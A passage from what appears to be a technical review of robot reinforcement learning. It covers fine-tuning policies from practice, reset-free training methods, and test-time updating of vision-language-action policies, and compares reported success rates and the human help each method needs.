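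Luo and colleagues also tested an older form of residual learning, which scored 0% on both the memory card and dashboard tasks. They attribute this to a weak base policy. But ResFiT later improved a base policy that succeeded only 14% of the time, so a low starting rate doesn't by itself rule out the approach. ResFiT used newer methods to stabilise the critic, and its tasks required less precise alignment. It's unclear from these two results which difference mattered more.

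*ReF-HIL* (September 2026) still used HIL-SERL as a baseline, comparing it with a new method on five real tasks. The new method shapes the critic's estimates around the actions a person chose.

### Large policies trained on their own attempts

A vision-language-action policy has billions of weights, too many to retrain after every attempt on a robot. The robotics company Physical Intelligence first addressed this by retraining in batches, with a method called RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π*0.6*). Robots attempt a task, people label the outcomes and sometimes intervene, and the company then retrains the policy on all the data collected so far.

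RECAP also trains a network to estimate how many steps remain until success. If the estimate falls from 100 to 80 over 10 steps, the robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in 10, so its actions had an advantage of +10. RECAP labels actions as positive if their advantage exceeds a threshold, and as negative otherwise. The policy trains on both kinds of action with their labels. In deployment it always receives the positive label, which steers it towards actions like those labeled positive in training. This lets the policy learn from failed attempts without learning to repeat them.

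For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections, raised throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, by 50%. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human interventions. After the first round, the success rate rose but throughput fell because the robot had become slower. After the second round, throughput had doubled.

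Compared with the same policy trained only on demonstrations, throughput more than doubled and failures fell by about half on espresso making and a harder laundry task. The gain comes from the robots' own attempts and people's corrections together. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. Amin and colleagues start each round of retraining from the original pretrained policy, because repeatedly continuing from the latest version risked drift. The method still relies on people for labels, corrections and resets.

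A newer method trains during practice instead. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), engineers first train the large policy to provide a compact summary of what it has extracted from the camera images, then freeze it. A small actor and critic use this summary and update hundreds of times a second on the robot. The actor also receives the large policy's proposed movement and learns to edit it, as in residual learning.

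The company applied this to the most delicate stages of four tasks, such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw, and made those stages up to three times faster. Training the robot to plug in an Ethernet cable took two hours, of which only 15 minutes was robot movement. The median attempt fell from 228 steps to 66, compared with 146 for a person controlling the robot remotely. The method suits tasks in which the large policy already handles all but one difficult stage. It does not address updating a large policy mid-attempt without a reward.

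### Practising in a copy of the scene

A robot can avoid most falls if engineers first recreate its surroundings in a simulator. In *TTT-Parkour*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this for a humanoid crossing stakes, wedges and narrow beams. A depth camera records the obstacle, and software turns the recording into a 3D model in 2 minutes 10 seconds. The policy then trains on this model with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, usually for about 8 minutes. The slowest of the 13 terrains needed 560 training rounds, or up to 37 minutes.

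In simulation, the average success rate across the terrains rose from about 28% to 99.8%. On the real robot, the pretrained policy failed every trial on most of the hard obstacles. After the extra training, it succeeded in more than 60% of trials on most of them and in every trial on the boxes and wedges, with five trials per terrain.

Accurate geometry was important. On four terrains, policies trained on models built from depth-camera data succeeded in 80% to 100% of real trials, compared with 20% to 40% for policies trained on handmade models. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the handmade shapes were too perfect.

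A scan of this kind captures the shape of the ground, but not how slippery or soft it is. It could help a robot place its feet on a row of stakes. But Smith and colleagues' pretrained policies failed on the lawn and the memory foam because of how those surfaces behaved underfoot, and to adapt to such surfaces, the robot still has to try them. Zhu and colleagues also note that a stronger general policy might need less adaptation.

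### Learning during work or between sessions

None of these systems changes its weights quickly enough to help a robot that is already slipping. Depending on the system, the weights change during a practice session, after it, or before the robot attempts the task.

| System | Source of experience | Human help | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Real practice | Occasional repositioning, batteries | After each attempt |
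| ResFiT | Real practice | Resets and success labels | Between attempts |
| HIL-SERL | Real practice | Demonstrations, corrections, some resets | Repeatedly during practice |
| RECAP | Real attempts at the task | Labels, corrections, resets | Between sessions |
| Physical Intelligence's small actor and critic | Real practice | Optional corrections | Hundreds of times a second during practice |
| TTT-Parkour | Simulated copy of the scene | Recording the terrain | Before the attempt |

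Most of these systems still learn from dedicated practice rather than productive work. A robot that plugs in the same cable for two hours, while someone unplugs it after each attempt, is in training even if it stands in the factory where it will be used. RECAP comes closest to learning from work because its data can come from attempts at the real task, but the robot doesn't learn from its mistakes until the next retraining.

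Despite this delay, fine-tuning has the advantage that the updated weights persist after a reset, unlike a latent context. Robots can also share what they learn. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes Learning While Deploying, a system that reuses experience across a fleet, so many robots can learn from one robot's failures.

Harmful changes to a policy can persist, so it helps if engineers can undo them. Nguyen and colleagues observe a trend towards small, reversible modules instead of changes to a robot's main weights. ResFiT fits this pattern because switching off its correction immediately restores the original policy. Engineers can undo full fine-tuning only if they kept a copy of the old weights.

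## How can a robot practise for hours without a person resetting the scene?

Smith and colleagues' quadruped could practise on a lawn because a recovery policy stood it up after each fall. A robot arm has a harder problem because it also has to recover the objects it handles. If an arm is learning to put a cup on a shelf, the cup is on the shelf after a success and may be under the table after a failure. Before the arm can try again, somebody has to reset the scene by returning the robot and its surroundings to a starting state. Autonomous, or reset-free, reinforcement learning aims to do without most of these resets.

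### What goes wrong without resets

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that each attempt begins from a fresh starting state. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) put the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 control steps, or a few seconds to a few minutes.

If the resets stop and nothing else changes, the arm may put the cup on the shelf once and leave it there, still earning the reward but never practising picking the cup up again. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) showed this in a simulated task of swinging a ball into a cup. An ordinary learner kept the ball in the cup once it had landed, and never learned to catch a ball hanging below the cup. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar result with a simulated hand that repositions an object. The object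 stayed near its target throughout training, but the trained policy did badly from other starting positions.

Long runs can also disrupt the critic's learning. Sharma and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run on an endless plane, where resets should make no difference. Performance dropped sharply when they lengthened the interval between resets from 1,000 steps to 200,000. They attribute this to the critic basing each value estimate on the next one, which creates a very long chain of estimates in a long run. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps fixed the problem for the cheetah, but not for a simulated fish that swims to a target, because the fish has to leave the target before it can practise reaching it again.

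The worst case is an irreversible state, one that no sequence of the robot's actions can undo. If a cup rolls out of the arm's reach, for example, learning stops until a person puts it back.

### Performance during practice and afterwards

In the formal setting that Sharma and colleagues propose, the robot begins from a starting state once and then keeps going. They model occasional help by giving each step a small probability ε of a reset:

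next state = ordinary result of the action, with probability 1 − ε; a fresh starting state, with probability ε

In conventional training, the average run between resets lasts about 100 to 1,000 steps. If a person intervened only every few hours or days, it would last about 100,000 to 1 million steps.

They score learning in two ways. Deployed policy evaluation adds up how far each successive policy falls short of the best possible one, π*:

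D = Σₜ [J(π*) − J(πₜ)]

J(πₜ) is the return that the policy learned by step t would earn from ordinary starting states. A low D means that the robot learned a good policy quickly, however untidy its practice was. Continuing policy evaluation is the average reward per step that the robot actually collects over its lifetime:

C = average of r₀, r₁, r₂, …

For the cup, D depends on how well the arm could put it away when tested, while C depends on how much of the time the cup has been on the shelf. A method can score well on one and badly on the other. In a simulated task of moving a mug onto a coaster, an ordinary learner with rare resets collected the most reward per step of any method tested (0.012) by leaving the mug on the coaster, but its final policy scored only 0.32 out of 1. A method called VaPRL collected 0.009 per step, and its final policy scored 0.98.

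C is the better measure for a robot that has to be useful while it learns, such as one that keeps a floor clean. D suits a robot that practises overnight and works the next day, and most of the methods below are designed for that case.

### A second policy that undoes the task

Eysenbach and colleagues train two policies in alternation. A forward policy puts the cup on the shelf, and a reset policy takes it down again and earns its reward for reaching a starting state. When both succeed, each leaves the scene ready for the other's next attempt.

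The reset policy's critic also helps the robot avoid trouble. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, the critic's value for an action is roughly the chance that the robot can undo the situation afterwards. The robot executes the forward policy's action a in state s only if

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

If the estimated chance of undoing an action is below a threshold, Q_min, the reset policy takes over at once, which is called an early abort. For example, with Q_min at 0.4, a robot arm could set a cup down in the middle of a shelf, where the chance of getting it back is perhaps 0.9, but not on the edge, where it is 0.3.

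Estimates for unfamiliar states are unreliable, so the method trains several critics. Suppose three of them give 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. A pessimistic rule that aborts if any estimate is below 0.4 would stop the arm, while a rule that applies the same threshold to the average, 0.43, would let it continue. Eysenbach and colleagues expected the pessimistic rule to require fewer manual resets but restrict exploration.

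In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method learned more slowly than standard training but eventually earned the same reward with half the manual resets. The robot still needs a manual reset if the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row. It can also make irreversible mistakes early in training, before the critic has learned to predict them.

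Returning the cup to the same spot every time limits the forward policy to practising from that spot. *Self-Improving Robots* (Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) describes MEDAL++, whose backward policy instead aims for the states a human demonstrator passed through on the way to the goal, so the cup might end up on the table or halfway to the shelf. A classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's states from the robot's, and the backward policy earns more reward for states that are harder to tell apart from the demonstrator's. A second classifier, trained on the final states of demonstrations, rewards the forward policy in the same way. Nobody has to score the attempts, but the learned rewards introduce their own errors.

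MEDAL++ was tested on a real robot arm, with 50 demonstrations of doing each task and 50 of undoing it. After 10 to 30 hours of practice per task, the policy was compared with one that had only imitated the demonstrations of doing the task.

| Task | Imitation only | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube, familiar starting positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasping a cube, unfamiliar starting positions | 8% | 82% |
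| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials of the best saved version of the policy, and choosing that version may inflate the results in both columns. The two cube rows suggest that much of the gain comes from practising without regular resets, which made the robot start from awkward positions that the demonstrations never covered. The robot also learned to try again after a missed grasp, whereas the imitating policy tended to carry on as if it were holding the cloth.

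The 2021 benchmark by Sharma and colleagues gave similar results. When they started the mug task from random positions, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance. Training with a forward and a backward policy reduced that loss to 14.3%, and VaPRL reduced it to 2%. Fewer resets can therefore produce a more robust policy, provided the robot learns the task at all. On the benchmark's simulated peg-insertion task, no autonomous method scored above 0.02, while training with frequent resets gave a perfect score.

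### Other ways to prepare the next attempt

Instead of undoing each task, the robot can start a different useful task where the last one ended. After putting a cup on a shelf, it can practise taking the cup down. If the cup ends up on its side, it can practise standing it up. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, trace this approach to Gupta and colleagues, who in 2021 trained a robot hand for over 60 hours without human resets. The approach works as long as every outcome, including the failures, is a possible start for some task in the set.

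VaPRL chooses the starting states in order of difficulty. The arm might first practise with the cup beside the shelf, where even a weak policy sometimes succeeds, and then with the cup progressively further away. This assumes that the robot can carry the cup to each new starting position.

R3L, a 2020 system by Zhu, Yu and colleagues, varies the robot's experience more crudely. Between attempts at the task, a second policy is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, so it would push the cup to places it has seldom been. Using only a camera and pictures of the goal, a three-fingered hand trained this way learned to turn a valve in 17 hours and to slide abacus beads in 5. It succeeded from nearly all the starting positions tested. These results were impressive for 2020, but neither the valve nor the beads could fall on the floor. With a cup, a policy rewarded for novelty has some incentive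 to push it off the table. In the MEDAL++ simulations, R3L also drifted away from the goal in larger workspaces and improved more slowly.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes an algorithm that learns to recognise and avoid irreversible states. If the robot enters one anyway, it calls a person, so nobody has to watch continuously. In simulation, the algorithm needed fewer interventions and less data than earlier methods.

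AI coding agents can also write the reset program. In *ENPIRE* (2026), they wrote one for a robot that plugs a graphics card into a motherboard. The program locates the card with cameras, pulls it out, uses motor torque to check the grip, and carries the card to a parking position. It also detects its failures and retries.

| Approach | What happens after an attempt | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
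| Leave No Trace | A reset policy returns the cup to the start | The robot can undo at least one kind of success, and a person handles the rest |
| MEDAL++ | A backward policy moves the cup to states from demonstrations | A person can demonstrate the undoing, and the robot rarely gets stuck |
| Tasks that set each other up | The robot starts a different task | Every outcome suits some task |
| VaPRL | The robot takes the cup to a start of suitable difficulty | The robot can reach that start |
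| R3L | A second policy moves the cup somewhere unfamiliar | Nothing can leave the robot's reach |
| *When to Ask for Help* | The robot calls a person if it is stuck | A person is available |
| *ENPIRE* | A program restores the scene | The program recognises the state it finds |

### Help from a web page or another robot

Some systems keep the human help but move it out of the room. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, built one called GEAR, in which people on the web see two states of the scene and say which is closer to the goal. GEAR fits a distance d to their answers:

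P(state 1 judged closer) = exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂))

If two positions of the cup have distances of 1 and 2 to the goal, the model predicts that people will pick the first about 73% of the time. The robot then heads for an intermediate state with a small distance to the goal.

Without resets, that state may be impossible to reach from where the robot is now. GEAR therefore chooses targets only from states that the robot has often reached from similar positions. In simulation, an earlier method without this check often chose unreachable targets and got trapped.

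A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room in 8 hours with 453 answers from 40 people, and an arm learned to push a bowl in one hour with 200 answers from 22 people. Both started with about ten demonstrations. This kind of help is easy to get because people can answer late and from anywhere. But they can't move objects through a web page, and Balsells and colleagues warn that exploration on a real robot can be unsafe.

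*Robot Trains Robot* uses a second robot to support and reset the one that is learning. An arm holds a small humanoid upright as it walks on a treadmill, yielding to its horizontal movements. The arm lowers by 2 cm every 50,000 control steps so that the support gradually disappears. The treadmill adjusts to the humanoid's pace, and the treadmill's speed provides the reward. If the humanoid's torso tilts too far or the arm's force sensor detects a strong horizontal pull, the arm lifts the humanoid to start again. This suits a laboratory, but a humanoid that needs to practise in somebody's kitchen would need the second robot there too.

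### Letting a vision-language model choose what to practise

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, make an awkward point about resets. Restoring a scene after an arbitrary failure can be harder than the original task, so a robot that could always do it might already have most of the skill it is supposed to be learning. Their system, FIND, accepts whatever scene the last attempt left behind. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, runs the practice in a loop:

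1. The model looks at the workspace and identifies which of eight predefined tasks are possible.
2. A scheduler picks one of them at random, favouring those that have gone badly.
3. The robot attempts it.
4. The model compares images from before and after, and judges whether the attempt succeeded. This judgement is the only reward.

The scheduler weights each possible task by

w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where p is the success rate over the last 20 attempts and ε is now a small minimum weight, which keeps mastered tasks in circulation. If the arm has recently succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts to take the cup down and in 10 of 20 to open a drawer, the weights are 0.1 and 0.5, and it practises the drawer five times out of six.

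The policy is a frozen vision-language-action model with a small learned correction, as in ResFiT. The robot applies the correction only when the critic predicts that the corrected action will be better than the original.

The vision-language model used in the experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 96% at choosing feasible tasks in 100 scenes and judged all 100 pairs of images correctly. The average success rate over eight tasks and five training runs, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. It improved much less without the scheduler or without the check on corrections.

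In one representative run, the robot made 456 attempts in 6 hours, and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in 7 it had jammed objects together, and in 2 an object had left its reach. Perhaps only those last 2 states were irreversible by the formal definition. A more skilful robot might have escaped from most of the others, but this one had seen little like them in training. Reversibility in practice therefore depends on the policy as well as the scene, which suggests that better base policies will need less human help.

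The workspace also made practice without resets easier, because its eight tasks formed four pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing the drawer. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not extend to tasks whose results leave nothing useful to do next. Cracking eggs is one example, because the robot can't undo it and would soon run out of eggs.

### What each attempt costs

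A success rate counts a quick failure and a slow one equally, and it leaves out the person who fetches the cube afterwards. Telrandhe and Sharma recorded these costs with a home-built arm that put a cube in a tray and took it out again. For every attempt they logged the time, the total joint movement (a stand-in for wear) and any human help. They propose choosing what to practise by

expected gain − (λ₁ × time + λ₂ × joint movement + λ₃ × interventions)

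where the λ values state how much the operator cares about each cost. This scheduler has not yet run on the arm. They have tested two simpler rules, over 51 minutes of robot time with frozen policies.

| | Keep trying whatever is possible | Also ask for help after two failures in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 | 21 of 32 |
| Execution time spent on failures | 27% | 36% |
| Joint movement per success | 7,690° | 8,326° |
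| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

Asking for help saved no human time here. After a failed attempt to place the cube, the next attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same as the overall 28 out of 47, so there were no runs of failures for a person to interrupt. The samples are too small to show that the second rule was worse. Most of its extra human time came from cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, including one repair of 130 seconds, which could have happened under either rule.

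Returning the arm to its home position and locating the cube took about a quarter of all robot time. An early version without the return failed all five attempts to place the cube, because every demonstration had started from the home position. Even with the return added, the placing policy succeeded in 60% of attempts during continuous practice, down from 10 out of 10 when a person had set up each trial. Success rates measured with careful resets can therefore be a poor guide to how well a robot will do on its own.

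Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) trained small quadrupeds for 20 hours over three days in an earlier experiment, described in *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Random exploration loosened screws and sometimes ruined motors, though limiting the motors' power prevented the motor failures. A scripted routine for standing the robots up was slow and didn't always work, while a person could set them upright quickly but had to stay and watch. The researchers began with two robots in one pen and later removed one to prevent collisions.

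### How unattended are current systems?

| System | Practice time | Preparation | Help during practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3L (2020) | 17 and 5 hours | Pictures of the goal | None |
| Quadrupeds (2020) | 20 hours | A pen with motion-tracking cameras | Constant oversight and repairs |
| MEDAL++ (2023) | 10 to 30 hours per task | 100 demonstrations per task | Resets during the first half hour, then about one an hour |
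| GEAR (2023) | 8 hours and 1 hour | About 10 demonstrations per task | 453 and 200 remote answers |
| FIND (2026) | 6 hours | 400 demonstrations across eight tasks | 30 rearrangements of the scene |

The oldest system in the table needed the least help, because its objects couldn't escape. MEDAL++ sometimes ran unattended for several hours, but it could get stuck even in states that were reversible in principle, and the occasional resets kept its data varied. Han and colleagues point out that demonstrations, labels, corrections, resets and safety monitoring are different kinds of work, and that removing one doesn't remove the others. FIND, for instance, needs no human labels during practice but does need somebody nearby. Han and colleagues also warn that a system which restores only convenient states may avoid the failures it should be learning from.

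The systems are hard to rank because researchers tested them on different tasks and counted human help in different ways. Researchers are still interested in common tests, as shown by *CRONOS* (2026), a new benchmark for robot manipulation without episodes.

FIND's log shows most clearly how far robots are from practising for hours unattended. Its robot needed a person's help every 12 minutes on average, and its longest run without help was 48 minutes. At the same pace, it would make about 608 attempts in an eight-hour night. Assuming the need for help arises independently on each attempt, the robot would have an even chance of getting through the night alone if it needed help about once in 880 attempts. It actually needed help about once in 15, nearly sixty times as often.

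A robot that needs help every 12 minutes can still save a lot of labour. If each rearrangement took one minute, one person could look after perhaps six such robots with time to spare, but would have to stay in the building all night.

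## Do large vision-language-action policies improve when updated in mid-task?

Updating a vision-language-action policy during a single attempt is harder than updating it between attempts over hours of practice. OpenVLA, a widely used open policy, has about 7 billion weights, but one attempt at putting a banana on a plate may supply only 160 control steps of data, all from the same table and none of them scored. The arm also keeps moving while the computer calculates an update, so a slow update can come too late to stop it from dropping the banana.

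Researchers have tried two main ways around these limits. One estimates a reward from the camera images, while the other uses no reward and adjusts only a small learned input to the policy. Both have raised success rates, but mostly by one to four percentage points, and gains that small are often hard to distinguish from noise.

### Estimated progress as a reward

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method called TT-VLA. A second pretrained network looks at the images so far and the instruction, and estimates how much of the task is complete, p, from 0 to 1. The reward for each step is the change in this estimate:

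rₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

If the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.43 as the gripper carries the banana towards the plate, the reward is 0.03. If the gripper then drifts away and the estimate falls to 0.41, the reward is −0.02. The policy can respond to the drift immediately, whereas a reward for final success would come too late.

The update maximises a clipped objective from a standard algorithm called PPO:

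min(ρr, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × r)

Here ρ is the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. Raising the probability of a rewarded action by more than 20%, or lowering that of a penalised one by more than 20%, brings no further benefit, which keeps each update small.

PPO normally trains a critic too, but one episode is far too little data for that. There is also an algebraic obstacle. Suppose the critic correctly valued each situation at the progress still to be made, 1 − p. The reward plus the change in value would then be

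(pₜ − pₜ₋₁) + (1 − pₜ) − (1 − pₜ₋₁) = 0

Every action would look as good as expected, so the policy would learn nothing. TT-VLA therefore drops the critic and credits each action only with its immediate effect on progress, so it ignores any later benefit. An arm that has gripped the banana badly may need to put it down and start again, but if the progress estimate falls when it does so, the update discourages putting it down.

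TT-VLA updates low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the model's frozen weights, every 8 steps, or up to 20 times per episode. It reloads the original policy before the next episode, which discards helpful updates as well as harmful ones.

The table shows average success rates in simulation, without and with TT-VLA. The execution tests changed starting positions or moved the object during the attempt, the visual tests changed textures or added image noise, and the semantic tests used new objects or wording.

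| Policy | Execution | Visual | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 14.0% → 16.1% | 29.9% → 33.8% | 23.6% → 25.5% |
| OpenVLA | 36.4% → 39.8% | 39.8% → 41.9% | 38.6% → 41.5% |
| TraceVLA | 26.9% → 29.0% | 59.5% → 60.3% | 45.1% → 46.8% |
| OpenVLA with earlier reinforcement learning | 81.5% → 84.2% | 78.3% → 80.0% | 74.9% → 76.4% |

In the test that most requires mid-task adaptation, where the simulator moved the object to a new place at the fifth step, OpenVLA's success rate rose from 36.3% to 42.9%, one of the larger gains.

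Each of the 15 tests had 240 trials per policy. If the trials with and without updating were independent, the difference between two success rates near 40% would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is larger than most of the gains. OpenVLA gained 2.7 points across all 15 tests pooled, with a standard error of about 1.2, which is reasonable evidence of a real effect.

The results are oddly consistent, though. Across four policies and 15 tests, updating raised the success rate in 56 of 60 comparisons and tied in the other four. If the trials were independent and the true gains were about two points, roughly a third of the comparisons should have shown a decline by chance. Shared starting positions could explain this, and so could choosing the learning rate separately for each test. The researchers also compared update intervals on three of the same tests. With unfamiliar tables,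 OpenVLA succeeded 57.1% of the time when it updated every 8 steps, 55.4% every 16 steps and 54.1% at every step, compared with about 55% when frozen. Most of the benefit in that test therefore depended on choosing the right interval.

The choice of reward also mattered. Liu and colleagues tried a method used with language models, which samples eight actions and rewards those that match the most common one. OpenVLA updated this way did worse than the frozen policy on all three tests, probably because the most common action can still be a bad one.

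TT-VLA improved on OpenVLA across nine tasks on a real robot arm, but each task had only ten trials. The method requires the probability of each action. OpenVLA provides this, but many newer policies generate a movement by gradually removing noise from random numbers, which makes the probability hard to compute.

### Adjusting a prompt instead of the policy

Zhang and colleagues' TTT-VLA works with these newer policies. It changes only a latent prompt, a block of learned numbers that the policy receives along with the image and instruction. During training, the network also uses the prompt to predict the gripper's position and whether it is open. The robot can measure both, so it can still compute the prediction error during deployment, as with the inverse-dynamics error in PAD.

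The main version of TTT-VLA updates its prompt only after the frozen policy has made about 800 attempts, not in mid-task. The update takes 500 gradient steps, or about 15 minutes on eight data-centre processors. When Zhang and colleagues updated the prompt as each observation arrived, success fell sharply. They suspect that a single observation is too little data to keep the prompt meaningful, whereas the main version averages over 128.

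When the batch update helped, it usually changed one important decision. In one simulated attempt, the original policy gripped a carrot but kept pushing down against the table, as if it had not yet picked the carrot up. The updated policy moved almost identically until the grasp, then lifted the carrot.

Across 800 paired attempts, 145 outcomes changed from failure to success with updating, and 114 changed from success to failure. If updating made no difference and these 259 changes were like coin tosses, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The policy's random sampling would change some outcomes even without an update, so the counts do not show how many of the changes the new prompt caused.

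### Trying an update on a shadow copy

In *VANE* (August 2026), Ji, Xia and colleagues tried to make updates during the task more reliable. They first found that a prompt adjusted for one task can harm performance on another. Adjusting a single prompt on four tasks together lowered the average success rate from 64.1% to 63.3%, while adjusting a separate prompt for each task raised it to 66.1%. VANE therefore stores eight prompts, and a small network blends the two that best suit the current image and instruction. The eight prompts contain 131,072 numbers in total, a tiny fraction of the number of weights in the policy.

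VANE also predicts the features of the camera image eight steps later, which is more useful than predicting the gripper's position because it requires some knowledge of how the scene will change. A frozen video network computes the true features when that image arrives.

The update follows four steps:

1. The robot acts with its current prompts while the system tracks which parts of the image the policy attends to. A sudden shift in attention, which can occur when the gripper closes on an object, triggers a proposal.
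2. The system makes one gradient step on a shadow copy of the prompts. The old prompts keep control of the arm.
3. Over the next four available predictions, the system runs both versions on the same images with the same random noise and compares their errors.
4. The system either commits the candidate, which then takes control, or discards it along with the optimiser's record of the step.

The comparison uses the relative improvement

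R = (old error − candidate error) / old error

The candidate must lower the average error on the 32 image patches that received the most attention when the proposal began, without raising the average error over the whole image. It must also lower the error on those 32 patches in at least three of the four predictions. Suppose the old error on the patches is 1.00 in every prediction and the candidate's errors are 0.97, 0.97, 1.01 and 1.01. The average improves by 1%, but the system rejects the candidate because only two of the four predictions improved.

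The old prompts stay in control, so the candidate doesn't influence the images used to judge it. But this also means the robot adopts the candidate without first trying its actions. A candidate can pass by predicting images better and still choose worse movements, just as PAD's prediction loss could improve while its agent got lost in the maze. The check guards against updates that fit one moment and predict the next few badly, but it can't detect a proxy that is wrong for the task.

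### How much the check helps

Ji and colleagues tested every combination of two proxies, one or eight prompts, and four ways of updating. The table gives average success on four simulated tasks with a WidowX arm. Each figure is an average over four versions of the policy saved at different points in training.

| Proxy | Prompts | No updating | Batch update before the test | Update whenever possible | Update with validation |
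|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper state | One | 64.3% | 63.9% | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| Gripper state | Eight | 67.5% | 68.1% | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| Future image | One | 67.5% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| Future image | Eight | 70.7% | 69.4% | 70.3% | 71.2% |

Plain online updating had almost no effect on average. Validated updating performed best in every row, with gains of 0.5 to 1.6 points over the frozen policy. In the third row, the researchers also tested keeping the attention trigger but accepting every candidate, and success was 67.3%. Updating less often therefore doesn't explain the rise to 69.0%. If the difference is real, it comes from rejecting candidates, which the system did about four times in five.

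The accepted changes are so small that they give some reason to doubt the 1.5-point gain. In the third row, the system made 612 proposals per evaluation and accepted 19.4%, or about 119. At the learning rate used, each step typically moves a number in the prompt by at most about 0.0000001, so 119 steps would move it by roughly 0.00001. The numbers in VANE's prompts are typically about 0.02 in size at the start of training. Such a small change could tip a few close decisions, but 1.5 points is a surprisingly large gain from it. The tests also didn't use matching random numbers for the versions they compared, though doing so would have removed some of the noise.

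The benefit was uneven on simulated tasks with a different robot, made by Google. Validated updating changed the four success rates by +0.4, −0.6, +1.1 and +0.3 points. Predicting future images gave lower success than predicting the gripper's state in all eight matched comparisons, although it had helped throughout the WidowX tests.

### Using force to correct the policy

*M²AdaptVLA* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a real robot. It trains a policy to predict its next movements together with the forces and torques expected at the robot's wrist. When the measurements arrive, the prediction error updates low-rank adapters in the first four layers of the policy's two main networks. Each update takes about 160 milliseconds on one GPU, fast enough to help during a single arm movement.

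The researchers tested this on a whiteboard-wiping task after either raising the whole board or flipping it and raising its rear edge. They ran 20 trials of each policy in each condition.

| | Frozen policy | Four layers updated | All 24 layers updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board raised | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Board flipped, rear edge raised | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Updating four layers reduced failures from six in 40 trials to one in 40. If updating had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 11% of the time, so the result is promising but not conclusive. Updating every layer was slower and, on the raised board, did worse than not updating at all.

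Force is a sensible proxy for this task because wiping depends on how hard the eraser presses. A force error directly reveals a raised board, while an error in predicting image features may have little to do with whether the grasp will hold. Force would be much less useful for a task like finding the right cup on a crowded table.

### Waiting for a batch of attempts

A robot can avoid some of these difficulties by collecting several attempts before updating. In *Juno*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) first use both successful and failed attempts to update a model that predicts the results of actions, because a missed grasp still shows what happens when the gripper closes in the wrong place. They then freeze that model and fine-tune the policy on successful attempts only, so it doesn't learn to copy the mistakes.

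On a real arm, the researchers collected 40 attempts in each of two difficult conditions. After the update, success rose from 8 to 13 out of 20 with heavy camera noise, and from 11 to 14 out of 20 under changing light. These gains are larger than most mid-task methods report, but 20 trials leave a wide margin of error. The method also needs a person or system to identify the successful attempts.

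*Verify, Act, Distill*, by Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026), uses extra computation to generate training examples. At each decision, the policy proposes eight movements, a separate network scores them, and the robot executes their weighted average. After ten attempts at a task, low-rank adapters learn to reproduce the averaged movements from the successful attempts. The policy can then run without the scoring network.

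Updating the policy raised its success rate on 40 simulated tasks from 54.1% to 70.6%. With 2,000 test attempts per version, noise can't explain this gain. However, the researchers deliberately started with a policy from early in training, so part of the gain may come from ordinary training it had missed. A better-trained starting policy improved only from 83.2% to 86.2%. Training the early policy to copy its own successes, without the scoring network, raised its success rate to 63.7%, which is more than half the gain. With frozen weights and the scoring network used on every attempt, the early policy reached 76.4%, higher than the updated policy without the network.

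Batch updating has too few successes to learn from when conditions are hard. On 140 tasks with altered scenes, the better-trained policy had no successes in 66, and average success rose from 20.7% to 24.5%. The method also installs each update without testing it, and performance fell on 5 of the original 40 tasks. Hiratsuka and colleagues leave safeguards against such losses to future work. Testing each new policy before adopting it would catch some of these losses.

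### Gains from training and gains from updating

TTT-VLA, VANE and Juno all change both how the policy is trained and how it adapts, so comparing the original policy with the final one mixes the two effects. On the same four simulated WidowX tasks, all three also report results for an intermediate version that has the new training but stays frozen during the task.

| Method | Original training | New training, frozen | New training, then updating | When it updates |
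|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-VLA | 51.1% | 63.5% | 67.4% | After about 800 attempts |
| VANE | 64.3% | 70.7% | 71.2% | During attempts |
| Juno | 60.9% | 68.5% | 72.7% | After a batch of attempts |

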